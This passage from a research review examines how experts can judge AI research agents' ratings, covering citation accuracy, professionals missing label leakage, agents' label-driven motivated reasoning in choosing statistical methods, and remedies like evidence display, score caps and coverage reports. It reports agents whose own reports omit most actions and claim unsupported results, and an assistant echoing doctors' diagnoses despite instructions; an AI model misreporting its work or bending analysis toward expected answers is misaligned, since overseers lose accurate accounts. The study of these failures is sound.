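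Liu and colleagues tested ordinary chat, not the slower research modes some companies offer. Purpose-built agents may do better. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes one that found five of the seven studies in a human meta-analysis, or six by a more lenient count, but this was one small case.

### Citations that don't support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents and checked whether each citation worked, was relevant and supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages. But the share of claims that the cited page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 48% of its claims.

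When the researchers raised the agents' limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. An expert who takes a long search as a sign of care might therefore put the most trust in the reports with the worst citations. The study didn't include human readers, so it can't show whether experts make this mistake.

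These figures probably make the agents look worse than they are. A language model did the checking and counted uncertain cases as failures, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The paper also reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses models cited were made up. Because results vary this much, an expert can't safely assume that a published figure applies to her own agent.

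Newer models still overstate what a source shows. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026), the models Astra, Luna and Sonnet described 18% to 24% of less closely related papers as near matches for a research question.

Many of these errors arise after the search. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* attributes 84.7% of the errors in the final reports of AI-Q, a research system from Nvidia, to the program that coordinates the other programs and assembles the report.

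### Whether professionals notice

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud as they worked with the same agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, an exercise that a software company had used to hire data scientists.

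The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. On its own, the agent tended to define "leaving" using the same variables it then used to predict it, a mistake called label leakage. For example, if it counts everyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as a leaver, a model that uses hours and meetings will be almost perfectly accurate but will have learned nothing about who actually leaves.

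Fifteen participants got as far as building a model, and 11 of them built one with label leakage without noticing. The 11 included four of the six participants with more data-science expertise and seven of the nine with less. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were experienced data scientists.

Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but understood their work less. A scale of how much of the work people did themselves had a rank correlation of −0.59 with completeness and +0.73 with understanding. Ma and colleagues also say that heavier delegators were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

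Experts scrutinised the agent's work more than other participants did, and all four participants who questioned it critically at the review stage were experts. However, three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of them had handed the work to three other agents and ran out of time to read the result.

Participants who said before the task that they trusted AI more with data-science work were much more confident in the result (correlation 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Participants with less expertise also expected to stay more involved than they did, by about one level on a five-level scale. Similarly, the analysts in Anthropic's experiment underestimated how much they had taken from their agent.

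Trust in AI may not be the main reason people missed the mistake. In a separate exercise without an agent, participants looked for errors in a finished analysis. More than half caught most of the errors visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with the evidence. No participant noticed that one passage explained what a negative correlation would mean when the correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero.

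The sample was small, and because the participants received their data, the study covered an agent's analysis but not its information gathering. *DeepFact* (2026) comes closer to studying gathering. It asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from AI research reports, and hid claims with known answers among them. Some of these hidden claims contained planted errors, including invented references and citations to the wrong source. The paper concludes that expert verification is unreliable under a heavy workload. Researchers could use similar planted errors to measure how well experts notice bad citations, but testing whether experts notice missing evidence would require removing evidence from the report.

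### Different conclusions from the same data

An agent can also reach the wrong conclusion from accurate sources because of its prior beliefs, or what it considers likely before seeing any data. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested this with four agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Yang gave them synthetic data on medicine, elections and military conflict, changing only the labels, not the numbers, within each subject. The main experiment had 1,800 runs.

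In the medical task, the agents analysed 20,000 invented health records to find out whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol or "X". Before seeing the data, all four agents had rated alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely. In the data, the exposure always raised the odds of cancer by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9.

GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful in every run labelled alcohol but in only 12% of those labelled vaccination. The result depended on which variables an agent adjusted for. Adjusting for patients' characteristics and earlier health recovers the true effect, but adjusting for later doctor's visits and medication hides part of it, because the exposure may have influenced them. Claude Opus 4.8 based its answer on the mistaken adjustment in 66% of the vaccination runs and 6% of the alcohol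 runs.

An agent might reasonably demand more evidence before concluding that a vaccine causes cancer, but that doesn't justify choosing a worse method. To test whether the agents were choosing methods by their results, Yang created another dataset in which the exposure had no effect but the mistaken adjustment made it appear to have one. The pattern reversed for two agents. GLM-5.2 preferred the mistaken adjustment in 20% of the alcohol runs and Gemini in 12%, while neither preferred it in any vaccination run. Claude avoided it in every run. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which seems fair given how much the agents differed.

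The labels shifted conclusions in the other subjects too. The agents estimated more election manipulation when the label was Venezuela than when it was the United States. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent. Its yes-or-no conclusions changed noticeably only in the election task, and it never preferred the mistaken medical adjustment.

Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between alcohol and vaccination. For GLM-5.2, it fell from 88 percentage points to 72 when Yang specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when the instructions also made clear which variables came after the exposure.

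An expert who checked GLM-5.2's sources in the vaccination runs would find nothing wrong, since the data were genuine as far as she could tell and the calculations matched the chosen method. To find a problem, she would have to ask what other methods the agent had tried and why it had rejected them. A verdict of "no harm" should also barely change her view, because the agent missed 88% of the harmful effects in those runs. Even if it never raised a false alarm, that verdict would lower the odds of harm by only 12%. And if she already thinks vaccines are safe, she may count that belief twice, once as her own and once as the agent's finding.

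Yang warns that users may expect a neutral analysis or guess an agent's beliefs wrongly. No users took part in the experiment, so how often this happens is unknown. The agents also received their data instead of gathering it, but the same beliefs could plausibly affect what an agent searches for and when it stops.

### Too much trust, too little, or trust in the wrong cases

The professionals in Ma and colleagues' study who were confident in a flawed model trusted it too much, while the recruiters who expected a voice agent to do worse than it did trusted it too little. Neither result shows whether experts can tell an agent's good work from its bad work.

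On the data with a real effect, GLM-5.2 was right in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccination runs, an average of 56%. An expert who gave each verdict a 56% chance of being right would be correct on average, but her estimate would be 44 percentage points too low for alcohol and 44 too high for vaccination. A general warning about AI would make her trust the alcohol results even less, when they deserved more trust. As *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* argues, people have to recognise when a system is reliable and when it isn't, and changing their average level of trust doesn't achieve that.

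Each participant in Ma and colleagues' study used the agent for only one task, so the correlations compare people who trust AI more with people who trust it less. They can't show whether people trust an agent in the right cases. To test that, researchers would need each expert's opinion of many reports, some based on thorough searches and some on poor ones.

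## What helps experts give an agent's rating the right weight?

Showing people the evidence behind an AI's answer seems to help them more than showing them an explanation or the AI's reasoning. In one 2026 experiment, people who saw passages from the source accepted about a fifth of an AI's wrong answers, while people who saw an explanation accepted about three-fifths. Most tests of such methods have used lay participants. None seems to have tried telling experts what the agent didn't look for, which is the most direct remedy for poor coverage.

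A remedy can raise an expert's trust without improving its calibration. Suppose an analyst follows 70% of her agent's correct ratings and 40% of its wrong ones. If a remedy raises these figures to 80% and 50%, she relies on the agent more but is no better at telling its correct ratings from its wrong ones. She may still make better decisions, because if the agent is right in 80 cases out of 100, she would follow eight more correct ratings and only two more wrong ones. But a remedy that calibrates her trust would raise the first figure and lower the second. Raees and Papangelis cite a similar definition of appropriate reliance, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

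### Showing the evidence

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online crowd workers assessed an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, half of which it got wrong. Participants saw each verdict with a certainty percentage and could open two documents on the same screen. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research.

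Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no detectable difference. They said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources, whereas 64% of these participants opened both documents for every claim. Having the documents on the same screen probably helped. The recruiters at micro1 seldom opened the interview transcripts, which were only linked in their reports.

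Participants partly used the AI's explanations in place of the evidence. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Participants who trusted the AI more also used its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). Both correlations are weak, and the direction of cause is unclear. People may have checked the documents because they distrusted the AI, or they may have come to distrust it after checking them and finding that it had made mistakes.

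Every group could open the documents, so the study can't show how much the evidence helped. Participants used the AI's verdicts 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right. The researchers also chose the documents and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. Participants could check a verdict against the evidence, but they couldn't check whether the AI had found the right evidence.

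Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied what people could use to check an AI's answers. They gave 162 lay participants 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the answers. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to each answer, and a third saw only an AI's explanation. The table's figures for the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted were calculated from the acceptance and accuracy rates that Irons and colleagues report.

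| What participants saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 91% | 26% | 45.8 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 84% | 19% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 98% | 60% | 25.4 |

People with the passages distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people with the full article, with a gap of 65 percentage points in both groups, and took 28% less time. They were also a little more suspicious of every answer. With the explanations, the gap was only 39 points. Overall accuracy reflects little of this decline, because someone who accepts nearly everything will still do fairly well when most answers are right. It was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanations, and these differences could be due to chance.

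This was a harsh test of explanations, because the researchers told participants that the AI would check whether each answer was correct but had instructed it to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Explanations from an AI that really checked its answers might do less harm. For answers that summarised or combined several parts of an article, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations, and possibly more accurate than those with passages. A rating of a start-up combines far more evidence than those answers did. The study also tested only how accurately an AI had read an article it was given, not how well it had searched.

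There is a little evidence on professionals. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with lay participants on tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made participants more likely to make the wrong decision when the AI was wrong, while highlighting the relevant text had no detectable effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

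*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. An expert may have to repeat the agent's whole search to find what it left out, so explanations may do little to expose omissions.

### Showing the reasoning

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how seeing an AI's reasoning affects people who know something the AI doesn't. They recruited 752 lay participants to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, then predicted whether new candidates would be hired. For each candidate, they recorded an initial decision, saw the recommendation of an AI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and made a final decision.

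For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines that reached the same conclusion.

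| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants in every group rightly agreed with the AI less once they had information it lacked. But among those who saw its reasoning, agreement fell less and accuracy improved less. The smaller improvement is partly because seeing the reasoning had made these participants slightly more accurate when they and the AI had the same information, which left them less room to improve. Their higher agreement after they got the extra information is harder to justify, because they knew that the AI lacked the most important fact about each candidate.

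In Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, it helped to tell people which inputs an algorithm uses, but here that did not cancel the effect of seeing the reasoning. Chen and colleagues caution that experts might resist the reasoning because they are surer of their own knowledge, or might find it more persuasive if it uses their field's jargon.

An agent's reasoning can persuade without revealing poor coverage because it concerns only the evidence the agent has. If a thorough agent and one with poor coverage would write equally convincing reasoning, the analyst can't tell from it which agent she has. Chen and colleagues' participants were no more persuaded by three lines of reasoning than by one, so they may have responded mainly to the AI giving reasons at all.

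Good citations can also hide poor coverage, as they did in Liu and colleagues' test of chatbots. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small research agent. One version's sources supported 58% of its cited claims, close to the study's best result, but its recall, a measure of how much of the relevant material it found, was only about 40%.

### Capping ratings that lack outside evidence

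A fund can also adjust the rating before the analyst sees it. Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, describe a system that a British fund, Sapphire Capital Partners, uses to screen start-ups. A high score is favourable. A language model reads the start-up's pitch and suggests scores, but ordinary software calculates the final score and limits how high it can go. The system works as follows:

1. The software retrieves the company's entry in the official register and runs up to ten web searches from fixed templates, covering the founders, news and funding, competitors, customers and the market.
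2. The model scores six categories from 0 to 100 and labels the support for each one as a web source, the register, the pitch alone or nothing.
3. The software caps the scores for market, finances, traction (signs of real demand) and differentiation if neither a web source nor the register supports them. The cap is 78 for an early-stage company, 70 if the stage is unknown and 60 for a growth-stage company, which should have left more public evidence.
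4. A second call to the model acts as a sceptic. It can lower any category by up to 20 points but can't raise one.
5. The software takes a weighted average, in which founders count for 2, vision for 1 and the other four categories for 1.5 each.

Suppose the model gives a growth-stage company 85 in every category, but only its finances have outside support. The caps lower market, traction and differentiation to 60, and the overall score falls from 85 to 72.5. If the sceptic then finds a contradiction and proposes 30 for traction, the software lowers it only to 40, and the overall score falls to 69.2. An early-stage company with the same scores and support would get 81.5 before the sceptic's review.

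Lowering only high scores makes sense if the main worry is missed evidence, which mostly weakens high ratings. But the cap depends on whether the system found support for the company's claims, not on whether it looked for bad news. For example, none of the search templates is for lawsuits, so a company with well-documented customers could avoid the cap on its traction score even if the system had missed a lawsuit against it.

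Tang and Carson tested the scores on 142 of the fund's past investments that were at least three years old. The rank correlation between score and financial return was 0.381 with the model alone, 0.384 with the cap, 0.435 with the sceptic and 0.451 with both. The cap added very little; it changed about half of the scores and lowered the average by only 1.23 points. The sceptic added more, but Tang and Carson didn't compare it with a second reviewer that could also raise scores, so the benefit may have come just from scoring each company twice.

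Hindsight could account for some or all of the correlation. The searches had no date limit, and successful companies leave more evidence. The system found outside support for 64% of the capped categories among investments that had more than doubled in value, compared with 38% among those the fund had written off. The model's training data may also have included what happened to some companies. The fund had invested in every company in the test, so the test provides no evidence about good companies that the system would have rejected.

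In a separate test, two analysts assessed 20 new applications. An application took 44.7 minutes by hand and 18.9 minutes with the system, including 9.5 minutes spent verifying sources and correcting errors. The cited sources fully supported 84% of 240 claims, but 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, and the analysts found nine important issues the reports had missed. The cited sources also did not confirm 6 of the 48 labels indicating outside support, and the analysts could have found support for 7 of the 32 categories labelled as having none.

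The study didn't measure whether the analysts trusted the scores, how much weight they gave them or whether their conclusions improved. Caps could even cause a new mistake. An analyst might mark a score down for lacking outside support when the software has already capped it for that reason, which would count the same gap twice.

### Disclosing how good an agent is

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (*When Life Gives You AI*, 2026) tested whether people make better use of AI when they know more about its quality. Their 330 lay participants classified skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

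Some participants knew nothing about the individual systems, while others saw an accuracy label for each one. All the good systems had a high-accuracy label, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had poor training data that the label did not reflect. A system with a low-accuracy label was therefore always bad, while one with a high-accuracy label was probably better than average.

Bayes' rule shows how much the labels should have helped. If six of the ten systems are bad, four good systems and two bad ones have high-accuracy labels. A system chosen from those six has a two-thirds chance of being good and would be correct 65% of the time on average. The researchers assumed that participants would be correct about 55% of the time on their own, so participants should have delegated when they had the labels and decided for themselves when they didn't.

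| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a random choice | Accuracy when choosing by label | Bad systems chosen without labels | Bad systems chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 32% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 57% | 35% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 92% | 85% |

The last two columns show how often participants who delegated picked a bad system. The labels helped them choose better systems, and in the first two groups this raised their earnings by the equivalent of about one extra correct answer in every ten. In the third group, choosing at random among the systems with high-accuracy labels would have led to a bad system 75% of the time. Participants picked a bad one 85% of the time, so they probably chose some systems whose labels showed they were bad.

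But the labels didn't change how often people delegated. Across participants with and without labels, people delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. With nine bad systems, they would have done better on average by never delegating. In another group, 30 participants learned exactly which system was good and still delegated only 58% of their decisions, although that system would have been right 90% of the time.

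Partial disclosure therefore helped people choose which systems to rely on, but not judge when to rely on one. The study looked at the systems' overall quality, including their training data, but not at how well they gathered evidence on a case. Participants also handed over whole decisions, whereas an expert weighs a rating against her own analysis. An investment fund with a single agent would probably learn little from an overall accuracy label. Separate coverage figures for listed and private companies would be more useful, because analysts could see which ratings deserve more trust.

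### Recording a judgment first

If an expert writes down her own view before she sees the rating, the rating can't influence that view. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* with 70 American doctors, who diagnosed written cases with an assistant based on GPT-4. Some used the assistant from the start. Others recorded their own answers first, then gave them to the assistant and revised them after reading its response.

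Doctors who used the assistant from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who started with the assistant scored 8.9 points higher. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors had scored before seeing the assistant's response. Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case, and those who started with the assistant took 631, but this difference could also be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

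The assistant was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it apparently didn't. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't seen any doctor's answers. A doctor could easily have mistaken this repetition for a second opinion. Experts who record a first judgment should therefore keep it from the agent until the agent has finished its assessment, which also reduces information overlap.

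The trial compared overall scores, so it doesn't show whether answering first helped doctors reject bad advice. The doctors received all the facts of each case, and the assistant did not have to gather any. In Chen and colleagues' study, participants always recorded a decision first, but they still gave in to the AI more often when they saw its reasoning.

*AI Watchdog* reports that, in single decisions, making people commit to an answer or delaying the AI's advice reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study in which three such methods failed when 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people in earlier work often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome.

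Recording a first judgment is still useful, because nobody can calculate an expert's weight on advice without one. But an expert who has to do a full analysis before opening the agent's report loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save. A fund might reasonably require that analysis only for a random sample of cases and for those with the most money at stake.

### Giving feedback

Feedback on results helped people match their trust to an AI's accuracy in at least one experiment. Students in Jones and colleagues' study followed an accurate assistant far more often than an inaccurate one when they learned the right answers, but followed the two about equally often when they didn't. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answer was right, and immediately learned whether their prediction was correct. Their predictions improved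 even when the AI was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for the same effect across 74 earlier studies. They compared the accuracy of people working with an AI to that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, the combination did about 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they got both explanations and feedback, it did about 0.30 better, although the interval for that estimate includes zero. People may need feedback to learn which explanations to trust.

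This comparison is suggestive at best, because only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback and none of them varied whether people received it. Feedback also has to be about something people can learn. Erlei and colleagues' participants found out after every round whether the decision had been right, but those without labels barely improved their estimates of how many systems were bad.

An investment fund can't wait years for results, but it can quickly check the agent's coverage by running it on companies with flaws the fund already knows about. Suppose the analyst thinks her agent is equally likely to be thorough, finding 90% of flaws, or to have poor coverage, finding 40%. If it misses one known flaw, the chance that it has poor coverage rises from 50% to 86%. If it finds the flaw, the chance that it is thorough rises to 69%. She learns much more from either result than from another high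 rating that she agrees with. The test should include obscure flaws as well as prominent ones.

### Reporting what the agent did not find

An agent could also report which sources it failed to open and which questions it left unanswered. No experiment seems to have tested whether this information changes how much weight experts give a rating, but judging by the arithmetic, it could help a lot.

Suppose the agent with poor coverage, which finds 40% of flaws and raises false alarms on 5% of sound companies, relies on court records that it can open for only half of the companies. It finds 75% of flaws when it opens the records and 5% when it doesn't. If a fifth of all companies have a flaw, a company the agent rates highly still has a 14% chance of having one. A coverage report would show the analyst whether the agent opened the records for each company. The chance of a flaw in a highly rated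 company is 6% if it did and 20% if it didn't. An analyst who declines companies with more than a 10% chance of a flaw would decline every highly rated company without the report, but with it she would invest in those whose records the agent opened.

Software should probably compile the report from a log of the agent's actions, because agents' own accounts leave out most of what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents mentioned only about 9% of their actions in their reports. They also focused on outcomes, and in some reports they claimed results without the actions that would have produced them.

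A useful report of an agent's searches would list the documents it saw but didn't open and the searches that returned nothing, because a count of searches wouldn't be enough. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) found that agents often left relevant documents unopened, even when these appeared near the top of their search results. Searching more made only a modest difference to the number of questions for which they opened a relevant document.

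Even a complete log can't list a source that neither the agent nor its designers thought of. To catch such omissions, the fund needs its own checklist of what an assessment should cover, such as court records, loan agreements and audited accounts. The software can mark each item as read, unavailable or never sought. The analyst would then need to look into only the gaps that could change her decision.
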